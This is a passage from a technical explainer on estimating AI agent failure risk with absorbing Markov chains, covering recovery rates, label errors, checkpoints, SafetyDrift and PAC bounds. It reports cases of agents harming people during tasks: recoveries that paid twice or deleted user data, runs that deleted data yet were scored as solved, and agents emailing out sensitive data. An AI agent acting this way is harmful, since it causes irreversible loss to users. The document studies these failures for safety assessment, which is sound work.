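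| Hu and colleagues | Six agents, desktop applications | The agent completes the task from a state in its own failed run, in at least one of three attempts | At most 25.5% |

Some rates in this table are per step and others cover the rest of the run, so they shouldn't be read as a range of estimates for r from which to pick a middle value. In TRAVERSE, switching from next-step correctness to eventual success raises the software figure and more than halves the terminal figure, with the same agents and labels.

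Similar recovery rates can also be misleading. Li and Cai found that Qwen3-8B corrected all its errors in 18% of the error-containing runs on BFCL-v3, and *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* reports about 20% for the same model on a later version of the benchmark. The similarity doesn't confirm the result, because an agent can solve a task without correcting a harmless error, and it can correct every error but then run out of steps. Errors also differ in how soon they become visible. A failed execution usually produces an error message immediately, but among the root causes in CUA-Recovery whose effects surfaced, half took at least 17 steps to do so.

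The same error can lead to different recovery rates. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on maths and logic problems in which researchers kept a false claim the same, character for character, and changed only its apparent source. The model's rate of explicit correction was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim appeared as a message from a user or a tool than when it appeared as the model's own earlier thought. Harnesses also differ in how they present errors to the model. Google's agent toolkit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model, while other harnesses pass on the error message and leave recovery to the agent.

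An estimate of r is therefore usable only with its definitions of error and recovery, and with the agent, harness and tasks it came from. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, particularly when two agents start from the same error states, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

### When the labels are wrong

Labelling thousands of runs by hand is expensive, so assessors will want to use language models, as Li and Cai did. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on finding the first mistake in a failed run. The best identified the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs. Allowing a margin of three steps either way raised the best results to about half, but that margin is large when error streaks last two steps.

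The models were better at judging whether a run contained any mistake. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the software runs that did, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. Newer models may well do better.

He et al. had more success in ALFWorld. In 78% of failed runs, their model labellers named at least one candidate within one turn of the true first mistake. However, the labellers knew how each run had ended and could name several candidates. Household chores in a text simulation are also easier to follow than a software repair.

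The effect of wrong labels depends on the kind of mistake the labeller makes. If the true values are 3% for q and 25% for r, and we ignore completion and permanent failure, a set of runs with 10,000 clean steps will contain about 300 errors that last four steps each, or 1,200 steps in error.

| What the labeller does | Estimated q | Estimated r | Apparent share of steps in error |
|---|---|---|---|
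| Labels everything correctly | 3.0% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Misses half of the errors completely, at random | 1.4% | 25% | 5.4% |
| Misses the longer-lasting half of the errors completely | 1.4% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Misses half of the steps in error, at random | 3.5% | 63% | 5.4% |
| Finds every error but also flags 2% of the clean steps | 4.9% | 35% | 12.5% |

The row for longer-lasting errors assumes that 150 errors are obvious and last two steps on average, while the other 150 are subtle and last six. A labeller who sees only the obvious ones counts 150 errors among 10,900 steps that look clean, which gives a q of 1.4%. They also count 150 recoveries in 300 steps of error, which gives an r of 50%. The agent thus appears to make half as many errors as it does and to repair them twice as fast. This is probably the most realistic case, since a labeller is likely to miss the same errors that the agent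 overlooks for a long time, especially if the labeller is a similar model.

Scattered labelling mistakes distort r in the same direction. If the labeller misses one step in the middle of an error, that error looks like two errors with a recovery between them, which raises the estimates of both q and r. A clean step wrongly labelled as an error also looks like a quick recovery, because the next step is usually labelled clean. Dating an error from when it becomes visible instead of from the step that caused it has a similar effect, because the error then seems much shorter than it was.

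Missed errors also make permanent failures seem to come from the wrong state. In the case with the subtle errors, 900 of the 1,200 steps in error are labelled "clean". If each step in error has the same small risk of permanent failure, three quarters of the failures will appear to come from the clean state. An assessor would attribute these to d, the chance of permanent failure straight from the clean state, instead of b. The model would still reproduce the total number of failures in the records, but it would greatly underestimate how many better recovery could prevent.

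## Permanent failure, and what it means to fail eventually

A failure belongs under b or d only if the assessor treats its outcome as permanent. A sent message, a leaked password and a deleted file with no copy are permanent, but a failed test is not, since the agent can edit the code and run the test again. Calling a state absorbing is therefore a claim about the world outside the agent. An assessor who makes repairable damage absorbing will overstate the risk, while one who puts a data leak in the error state will understate it, because the model will then allow runs to recover from the leak.

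*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, restoring a report from a backup does not undo the mistake once a client has received the wrong version. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and rate 536 tools that agents use. The last column of the table below adds where a mistaken action of each class would leave a run.

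| Class | What undoing the action takes | Tools | State after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 | Clean or error |
| Restorable | The agent writes back a saved state | 31 | Error |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | 18 | Error |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Error only if that help arrives during the run |
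| Irreversible | Nothing can undo it | 115 | Permanent failure |

The ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

The class also depends on circumstances that a tool's name does not reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs with unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. In another test, they restored a file to its state before the agent's edit, which also erased a colleague's later work.

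Benchmark scores cannot replace this judgement because, as Wang and colleagues note, a benchmark can score a run as solved even when the run deleted data.

### What a checkpoint can undo

The same error can cause permanent failure in one environment and be harmless in another. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. The object left the table as often as before, but no run ended in permanent failure. In the chain's terms, the shelf reduced b to zero without changing q.

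A checkpoint is a saved state that a software agent can return to after an error. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which the harness can restore only in part. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a tool that saves both the context and the files in the agent's working directory each time the harness calls the model. A stuck agent can return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice with a note on what went wrong.

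In one test of AgentRewind, checkpoints made otherwise permanent damage recoverable. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid files. An agent without checkpoints made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals, so it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, restored the original files and completed the task.

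Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had ended after failing the same check five times in a row, and continued each one from identical copies. The agent completed 8% of them without rewinding and 30% with it. So some of these runs had not failed permanently, though most stayed stuck even with rewinding.

Wang and colleagues offer a likely reason. They had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to state that a local restore does not reach. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

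The agents failed because they did not revise the belief or plan behind the error, so the 56 runs should not be read as permanent failures. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was very little irreversible damage. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. For most of this sample, the problem was a low r rather than a high b.

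AgentRewind's note addresses this problem and seems to matter a great deal. On a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62% without rewinding, 88% with the full tool, and only 51% when it rewound without the note. When the tool rewound the context but left the changed files in place, success fell to 44%. An agent whose memory no longer matches its files can therefore do worse than one that never rewinds.

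AgentRewind's checkpoints restore files in the working directory, but they cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. In the Markov chain, checkpoints therefore move much file damage from permanent failure to the error state, but damage from messages, payments and leaks remains in permanent failure. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

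Recovery can also cause harm. An agent that rewinds past a payment may pay again, because the payment is no longer in its context. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where a block of the agent's code had failed after some of its changes took effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighting the sample to represent all cases gives an estimate of 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something the agent had already done, and the rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A change that makes an agent attempt more repairs could therefore raise b along with r.

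### Harm that passes through no error state

In the three-state model, a run can fail permanently only after at least one step in the error state. But an agent that is not in the error state can email a confidential file to the wrong person, making a mistake and causing permanent harm in the same step. A crash can also end a run, whether or not the run contains an error. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents.

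Let d be the probability that a clean run fails permanently at the next step. The top row of the matrix becomes 1 − q − d, q, d. Of the two earlier equations for the mean times to failure, T from clean and U from error, only the first changes:

T = 1 + (1 − q − d)T + qU

Solving the two together gives

mean time to failure from clean = (q + r + b)/(qb + d(r + b))

which is the earlier formula when d = 0. A direct jump of one in a thousand has these effects:

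| Agent | Mean steps to failure, d = 0 | Mean steps to failure, d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05 | 220 | 183 |
| r doubled to 0.5 | 387 | 283 |
| b cut to 0 | Never fails | 1,120 |

In the last row, no error ever turns fatal, yet the agent still lasts only 1,120 steps on average. It spends 1,000 of them (1/d) in the clean state and 120 in the error state, where the model allows no direct jump to permanent failure. Better recovery cannot raise the 1,000, because recovery acts only on runs in the error state.

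The share of failures caused by direct jumps also rises as agents get better at recovery, from one in six at r = 0.25 to about one in four at r = 0.5.

Changing the action itself does reduce d. If the harness holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, a wrongly addressed email is a recoverable error while it waits and becomes a permanent failure only when it is sent. Some of d then moves into q, and the agent or a person has a chance to catch the mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a similar system, Cordon, which stages outward effects and checks them before release.

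### SafetyDrift: a chain with no way back

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted an absorbing chain to agent runs to predict safety violations. It studied harm that builds up from reasonable steps. For example, an agent can leak information by reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it to someone outside, though none of these steps is a leak on its own.

Claude Sonnet attempted 40 tasks in a simulated environment, which gave 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps, averaging 8.3. Three facts were recorded at each step: the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used so far, and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run is at the elevated level once the agent has read credentials, and at the violated level if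 the agent then makes an irreversible network request.

They estimated the matrix from 2,375 transitions in 285 of the runs:

```
from \ to     safe    mild    elevated   critical   violated
safe          0.54    0.32    0.14       –          –
mild          –       0.74    0.13       0.00       0.13
elevated      –       –       0.81       0.12       0.07
critical      –       –       –          0.93       0.07
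violated      –       –       –          –          1.00
```

All the entries below the diagonal are empty, so a run never returns to a lower level. This is largely by design, since the records of data read and tools used can only grow. The intermediate levels therefore measure exposure rather than error, and the chain has no equivalent of r. Leaving out downward transitions is also a modelling choice, because one could reasonably move a run back down if a harness removed the credentials from the agent's context, as a rewind would.

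Taken over all tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3% from mild but only 29.5% from critical, which looks backwards. The explanation is that mild states occur mostly in the kinds of task where violations are common. Separate matrices for the four kinds of task give very different risks:

| Kind of task | Runs with a violation | Risk of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
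| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% from any level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% from any level |

The figure of 100 out of 100 is partly a result of the labelling method. The labelling system recorded that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it did not check the email's content. An agent that removed every personal detail before sending would still count as having permanently violated safety. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks.

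They also tested whether the current level is enough to predict the next one. A first-order model uses only the current level, a second-order model adds the level before it, and a third-order model adds the one before that.

| Model | Correct predictions of the next level | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 75.3% | −0.631 |
| Second-order | 81.6% | −0.546 |
| Third-order | 83.6% | −0.494 |

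A chi-squared test rejected the first-order model (p < 0.001), so the sequence of levels is not memoryless. Dhodapkar and Pishori call the improvement modest and keep the first-order model for its speed. The 75.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest entry in every row of the matrix is on the diagonal, so a model that uses this matrix always predicts that the level will stay the same. The log-likelihoods are more informative, and imply that the typical probability a model gave to the actual next level rose from 53% to 61%.

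This matters more for long forecasts than for monitoring. A monitor built on the first-order chains caught 94.7% of the violating test runs, and a second-order version did exactly as well. A monitor only has to rank situations by risk over the next few steps, while a forecast over thousands of steps needs accurate probabilities.

### Does every unsupervised agent eventually fail?

The most striking statement in the paper is that "every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised". Dhodapkar and Pishori list this among the things their empirical analysis revealed, although 171 of their 357 runs ended without a violation. The statement is really a theorem about the chain, and it needs three premises:

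1. A run can reach a violation from every other state.
2. A run cannot end in any other way.
3. The probability of a violation does not fade away as the run goes on.

Given these premises, the probability of an eventual violation is 1 whatever the data. Suppose we divide every entry in the "violated" column except the last by 1,000, and add the probability removed from each row to the chance of staying in the same state. The mean time from safe to a violation rises from about 14 steps to about 14,000, but the probability of an eventual violation is still exactly 1. It is also 1 for system administration and debugging, where only 3% to 4% of runs had a violation.

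The paper derives the result from the rule that risk levels never fall, but that rule is neither necessary nor sufficient. The three-state model allows recovery, and all its runs still fail eventually. Conversely, a violation under the paper's own rules requires the use of a network tool, so an agent without one could read credentials, run code and remain at the critical level forever. Premise 1 is therefore false for some agents, depending on their permissions.

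Premise 2 fails for most agents in use today, because they finish their tasks. All the runs in this study stopped within 25 steps. If the 90 system administration runs were of average length, they took about 750 steps in total, and their four violations amount to a risk of roughly 0.5% per step. At that rate, a chain without a completion state gives a 99.5% chance of a violation by step 1,000, while adding a completion state makes the chance that a run ever has a violation about 4%, as in the data.

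Something like the original statement still holds in two situations. The first is an assistant that looks after an inbox indefinitely, which has no natural completion state. The second is an organization that may start a new run every day. If each run has an independent 4.4% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is about 99%. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that resetting a system at regular intervals caps the risk in each episode. In their simulator, a reset also puts the fallen object back on the table, but starting a fresh agent does not retrieve data that the last one leaked.

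Premise 3 is the least obvious. Shaik and Venkataraman prove that failure is certain if the hazard at every step stays above some fixed positive number. A chain with constant probabilities meets this condition once its mix of states has settled, but a real agent might not, for example if it does the dangerous part of a job early. If the hazard at step t is 0.01/t², the hazards sum to less than 0.017, and 98% of runs never fail however long they continue. If it is 0.01/t, the sum grows without limit and failure is certain, but 87% of runs still haven't failed after a million steps.

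Dhodapkar and Pishori largely accept the point about completion. They write in their discussion that the result applies to agents that run indefinitely without supervision, that real agents complete tasks and stop, and that the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of the task. Their five-step risks are figures of this kind.

Three agents that can fail at any step with a constant probability show how much more a fixed horizon reveals. In the last column, each agent also has a 10% chance of finishing at each step.

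| Risk per step | Within 10 steps | Within 1,000 steps | Eventually, if it never finishes | Eventually, if it can finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 99.996% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001% |

The fourth column doesn't help in choosing between these agents or checking one against a safety target. The risk within n steps is useful for both, as long as n matches the planned deployment and the model lets finished runs stop. It is also much harder to get right, because it depends on the actual values of q, r, b, d and s, while establishing that the eventual risk is 100% requires knowing only that certain probabilities are not zero.

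## Estimating transition probabilities from labelled runs

Once every step has a label, estimating a chain is mostly counting. For each state, an assessor counts how often runs moved from it to each other state, and divides each count by the number of steps that began there. The count of permanent failures is usually the least reliable, because there are so few of them.

Suppose an assessor has 50 runs of an agent that looks after a shared inbox, a job with no natural end. Ten runs failed permanently, after 20 steps on average, and the other 40 reached a limit of 50 steps. That makes 2,200 steps in all:

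```
               to clean    to error    to failure    total
from clean      1,940         60           0         2,000
from error         50        140          10           200
```

The estimates are q = 60/2,000 = 0.03, r = 50/200 = 0.25 and b = 10/200 = 0.05. They match those of the recovering agent in the earlier examples, whose mean time to failure was 220 steps.

### Why dividing the counts works

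If the chain is right, the probability of this exact record is the product of the probabilities of all its moves:

(1 − q)^1940 × q^60 × (1 − r − b)^140 × r^50 × b^10

The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the set of values that makes this product as large as possible. Only the first two factors contain q, so we can deal with the clean row by itself. The logarithm of those factors is 1,940 ln(1 − q) + 60 ln q, which peaks where 60/q = 1,940/(1 − q), and that gives q = 60/2,000. In the error row the same calculation gives

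50/r = 10/b = 140/(1 − r − b)

so the three probabilities are in the proportions 50 to 10 to 140, and since they must add up to 1, each is its count divided by 200. The rule holds for any number of states. If runs moved cᵢⱼ times from state i to state j, and cᵢ steps began in state i, the estimate is cᵢⱼ/cᵢ.

All 60 errors in this dataset ended, 50 in recovery and 10 in failure. Whenever every error has ended, putting the counts into the formula for the mean time to failure, (q + r + b)/(qb), reduces it to the total number of steps divided by the number of failures. Here that is 2,200/10 = 220 steps, which the assessor could have calculated without labelling any errors.

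Similarly, when every run either completes or fails, the fitted chain's long-run chance of failure exactly equals the share of recorded runs that failed. This holds whether or not the runs behave like a Markov chain, so the agreement is not evidence for the model. The error labels start to matter when we estimate something the records don't directly show, such as how the risk of failure would change if r doubled.

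### Runs that reach a step limit

The 40 runs that reached the limit had neither failed nor completed. The counts above include every move these runs made and add no ending. The state a run is in when it stops does not count as a visit, because nobody saw the next move. Other treatments give very different forecasts from the same records:

| Treatment of the 40 cut-off runs | Forecast |
|---|---|
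| Count their moves and add no ending | Mean time to failure of 220 steps |
| Leave them out | Mean time to failure of 20 steps |
| Record their last step as permanent failure | Mean time to failure of 44 steps |
| Record their last step as completion | 20% chance of ever failing |

Leaving out the runs that had not failed is the worst of these options, because only failed runs remain. Recording them as complete caps the estimated risk of failure at 20% at every horizon, while the chain fitted to the observed transitions gives 36% by step 100.

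Counting moves up to the cut-off is safe when the limit is fixed in advance. If a supervisor instead stops runs that look dangerous, based on signs that the state labels do not record, the estimate of b will be too low, because many of the stopped runs would have failed soon afterwards.

### How much ten failures can tell us

The estimate b = 0.05 comes from 10 failures in 200 error steps. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 0.027 to 0.090. If we keep q and r at their estimates, increasing b from the bottom of this interval to the top reduces the mean time to failure from roughly 370 steps to 140 and raises the risk of failure within 100 steps from 23% to 52%.

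Allowing for uncertainty in q and r as well widens the range for the mean time to failure only slightly, to about 120 to 400 steps, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the number of failures. The relative standard error of the mean is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, or about 30% for ten failures. To estimate the mean to within 20%, the assessor would need about 100 failures, or about 500 runs of this agent. For an agent that fails a tenth as often, the assessor would need about ten times as many steps.

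The *bootstrap* gives an interval without a formula. A program draws 50 runs at random from the 50 on record, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates q, r, b and the mean time to failure from the new set, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its 95% interval.

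The program has to draw whole runs, not single steps, because steps in the same run share a task, a prompt and the agent's earlier mistakes. The 2,200 steps therefore carry less information than 2,200 independent steps would. Suppose that 15 of the 50 runs contain four errors each and the other 35 contain none. Drawing single steps gives an interval for q of about 0.023 to 0.038. Drawing whole runs gives about 0.014 to 0.046, which is about twice as wide, because the estimate of q now depends heavily on how many of the drawn runs contain errors. Real records can be this uneven, as the terminal runs in TRAVERSE were.

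If the 50 runs are five attempts at each of ten tasks, the program should, for the same reason, draw tasks and take all five attempts at each. None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels, which can shift the estimates of q, r and b by more than the width of the interval.

### Adding imaginary counts

If the agent had never failed in those 200 error steps, the estimate of b would be zero, and the chain would predict that the agent never fails, however long it runs. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) describes how a rare outcome will often be missing from the sample, and how a common measure of prediction error becomes infinite if the estimate assigns zero probability to a possible outcome.

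The usual remedy is to add a small number α to every count before dividing. If k moves are possible from state i, the estimate becomes

(cᵢⱼ + α) / (cᵢ + kα)

Adding one to each count is called *Laplace smoothing*. According to *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025), Laplace proposed it for two outcomes, using an early form of Bayesian reasoning. The estimate is what someone should predict after seeing the data if they initially considered every possible set of probabilities equally likely.

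The *Dirichlet distribution* generalizes this starting point. It is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, such as one row of a transition matrix, and its parameters act as imaginary counts. After observing some moves, an assessor adds the real counts to the imaginary ones to get a new Dirichlet distribution. Its average is the smoothed estimate, and its spread gives an interval for each probability. With 10 failures in 200 error steps and α = 1, the interval for b is nearly the same as the Wilson interval.

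This works well when the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, but the count of permanent failures is often zero. Take a chain with five transient states plus completion and failure, so that k = 7, and suppose that runs visited each transient state 1,000 times without a single failure. Adding one to each count gives a failure probability of 1/1,007, or about 0.001 per visit. No observation suggested that number. It comes from the prior, and a different choice of α gives a different forecast for an agent that works for 5,000 steps without stopping:

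| Added to each count (α) | Failure probability per visit | Risk over 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 99% |

In this example, adding one to each count gives a failure rate that is too high for the data. This puts one imaginary failure in each of five rows, or five failures in 5,000 steps, which is about 0.001 per step. If the true rate were the same in every row and above 0.0006 per step, the chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 steps would be less than 5%.

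Smoothing can also make a state look safer than it is. If three runs entered a state and all three failed at the next step, the smoothed probability of failure is (3 + 1)/(3 + 7), or 40%.

*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) states that each row of the chain must be a random draw from the matching Dirichlet distribution for adding α to each transition count to give the best possible prediction. With α = 1 and seven outcomes, the average probability of moving straight to permanent failure at each step would be 1/7. Nobody would deploy an agent that failed that often, so the condition poorly describes the probabilities of permanent failure, which matter most here.

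The inbox dataset shows a milder version of the problem. Adding one to all six counts shortens the mean time to failure from 220 steps to 186. About half of the change comes from the count added for a direct jump from clean to failure, which never happened in 2,000 clean steps. An assessor who knows that such a jump is impossible can leave it out of the smoothing, which gives a mean of 203 steps. If nobody knows whether it is possible, showing the forecast for several values of α is better than relying on a default value.

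### Letting a program choose the states

So far the states have been clean and error, and someone has to judge which one applies. Several groups instead use programs that build states directly from the logs. Adding more states describes behaviour in more detail but leaves fewer visits to each state for estimating its row of the transition matrix.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) defines the state simply as the kind of action or message that came last. This gave between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets. RPNI, an older algorithm for learning models of this type, produced between 382 and 59,510 states on five of those datasets. On average, RPNI's predictions of the next action were worse than those of a model that ignored the state, because most of RPNI's states had too few visits.

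Their program also deletes any move that occurs only once in the whole dataset, unless it is the only known way out of its state. That is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but a move into permanent failure may well occur only once.

Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to see every move at least once. If there are 51 different moves and each occurs in at least 1% of runs, then ln(51/0.05)/0.01, or 693 runs, will include all of them with 95% probability. The formula assumes that runs are independent, and dependence between them raised the number needed by about 11% on average. The number also grows quickly as moves become rarer. If the rarest move occurs in one run in 10,000, the formula gives about 69,000 runs, and many datasets of that size would contain the move only a few times.

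### TraceToChain

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, first turns each step into a list of numbers. These can come from simple rules that record the type of tool, any error code and whether the step was a retry, or from a language model that encodes the agent's written reasoning.

A clustering program then groups similar steps. It starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. It stops at the number of groups for which steps are closest to their own group relative to the next nearest. The groups become the chain's transient states.

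The next step is to count the transitions between each pair of states and add one to each count. With m transient states and two absorbing ones, the estimated probability of a transition is its adjusted count divided by the number of visits to the starting state plus m + 2. Runs that were cut off contribute the transitions before the cut-off but no transition to an absorbing state, as in the inbox example.

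TraceToChain then makes two checks, the first of which compares the fitted chain with a second-order chain, which also takes the previous state into account. A second-order chain nearly always fits the data better because it has more parameters. With five transient states, it has about 150 free probabilities, while the first-order chain has 30. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) therefore penalizes each parameter, and here the second-order chain has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120.

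The other check compares the number of steps successful runs take with the number the fitted chain predicts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative curves. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if this gap is small enough to be due to chance and the first-order version has the lower AIC.

Simulations show why the procedure needs both the timing test and the AIC comparison. On 15 datasets generated by a second-order process, the timing test alone never rejected the first-order model, while the AIC comparison rejected it all 15 times. On 30 datasets from a true first-order chain, the two checks together wrongly rejected none. Processes with quite different step-to-step behaviour can have almost the same distribution of finishing times, so a good match on timing is little evidence that the states are adequate.

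The timing test is also limited for a safety case because it uses only runs that succeeded. A chain could predict the timing of success perfectly and still be quite wrong about when runs fail. The AIC takes failures into account, but ten failures among thousands of moves hardly affect the score.

TraceToChain calculates intervals in two ways, from the Dirichlet distribution for each row and from a bootstrap that draws whole runs. A single entry can rest on very little data. For an agent design called ReAct, TraceToChain estimates a 3.4% chance of going directly from the "retry" state to success, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Those figures correspond to one observed success in 51 visits, plus one success added by smoothing. Without smoothing, the estimate would be 2%.

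The two kinds of interval had almost the same width, with medians that differed by about 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected for these simulated runs, because every run of a given design came from the same chain. On real runs of mixed difficulty, the bootstrap would probably give wider intervals, as it did for the uneven inbox data. The standard bootstrap keeps the original groups of steps. Repeating the clustering for each draw gave wider intervals, so part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of states.

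For each of seven agent designs, the paper's main validation fitted a chain to 200 runs and used it to predict the success curve of another 200 held-out runs, meaning the share that had succeeded by each step. The predictions were off by at most 5.3 percentage points, about what chance alone could produce with 200 test runs.

But a program, not real agents, generated these runs from a known absorbing chain, with states modelled on MAST, a study of how multi-agent systems fail. The program then added noise to the features and cut about 5% of the runs short. The result shows that TraceToChain can recover an absorbing chain from runs that one generated, but, as the paper acknowledges, it is not evidence that real agents behave like one. The paper's targets for future work include public logs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

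### Splitting states with TriCEGAR

In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) group steps by what the agent is likely to do next, whereas clustering groups steps that look alike. At each tool call, their program saves a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree from yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each leaf of the tree is a state.

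The program chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about the next tool call. Suppose the agent next ran the tests in 50 of 100 snapshots and committed its code in the other 50, so the uncertainty is one bit. If it committed in 45 of the 50 snapshots where the tests had passed, and ran the tests in 45 of the 50 where they had not, then asking whether the tests had passed cuts the uncertainty to 0.47 bits.

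The tree's questions can miss an error the agent has not noticed. The agent makes the same next tool call with or without the error, so the tree has no basis for separating the two situations. Koohestani and colleagues mention that the questions could instead be chosen to separate runs that later broke a rule from runs that did not. This could help, but it requires a record of each run's outcome.

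The resulting model is a Markov decision process, which models the agent's choice of tool separately from the result of using it. For each state and tool, the program estimates the chance of each result by dividing counts. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from such models, then finds the highest chance of success and the lowest chance of failure over all possible ways of choosing tools. Both are best-case values. A safety case would need the highest chance of failure, which a model checker can also calculate.

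TriCEGAR describes a plan to improve the states using the model checker's results. If the model contains a path that breaks a rule, the program looks for that path in the recorded runs. If no run took it, the path may exist only because one state merges different situations. For example, a state called "file edited" might include runs with both passing and failing tests. The model would then contain a path from failing tests through "file edited" to a commit, even if every recorded agent fixed its tests before committing. Splitting the state with another question, such as whether the tests pass, removes the path.

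This rule can wrongly exclude a path that is missing from the records because it is rare. TriCEGAR adds nothing to its counts and gives every unobserved move a probability of zero, which is the opposite bias to Laplace smoothing. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will usually have a probability of zero in a model built from 1,000 runs.

The refinement has also mostly not been built yet. The prototype learns the first tree and rebuilds it as new runs arrive, but no version of the loop handles probabilities yet. In a test on 1,000 normal sequences of randomized file operations and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies, the prototype detected the anomalies but raised many false alarms about the balance of reads and writes. Koohestani and colleagues think some of its states were too broad.

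### ProbGuard and the number of runs needed

In *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), experts choose the conditions that define the states. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The experts also list which moves between states are possible, and the program adds one to the counts of only those moves, so a crashed car isn't given any probability of reaching its destination.

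ProbGuard also gives a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound on its estimation error. Such a bound has the form "with 95% confidence, the calculated risk is within 10 percentage points of the true risk". The program collects runs until every state has enough visits for the bound to hold.

The number of visits needed to a state depends on how much a small error in one transition probability can change the model's predictions. Suppose a car leaves its current state with a probability of 0.00002 per step and is then equally likely to crash or reach safety, so its chance of crashing is 50%. Overestimating the per-step probability of a crash by 0.00001 raises the estimated chance to 67%. A *conditioning number* measures this amplification, and the number of visits needed grows with its square.

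| Domain | Conditioning number with smoothing | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot, with smoothing | 1 to 481 | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Simulated driving, without smoothing | 10 million to 100 million | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

In the driving simulations, the car stayed in its current state more than 99.9% of the time, and some transitions had probabilities below 0.00001. With smoothing, the bound required an impractical number of runs, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues returned to plain frequencies for these simulations. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only the one risk they monitor. It needs few runs because the fitted chain's estimate for this risk is the share of recorded runs that failed.

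Neither domain had enough runs for its guarantee to hold. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say they wanted to see whether warnings from 30 runs would be useful, rather than to certify the models. Even with enough runs, a margin of 10 percentage points is too coarse for rare permanent failures, since an estimate of 2% would be compatible with a true risk of 12%.

The bound also takes the states as given. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that it covers errors from limited data but not from a poor choice of conditions. Suppose the danger of an unattended stove depends on whether there is water in the pot, but no condition records this. Then 100,000 runs will give a precise estimate of the average risk across full and empty pots, which is the wrong risk for either kind.

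## Whether the current state is enough: the memorylessness assumption

The past also helps with prediction when the states omit a condition, such as whether there is water in the pot. Knowing that the robot filled the pot three steps ago then helps to predict a fire, but a memoryless chain cannot use that knowledge.

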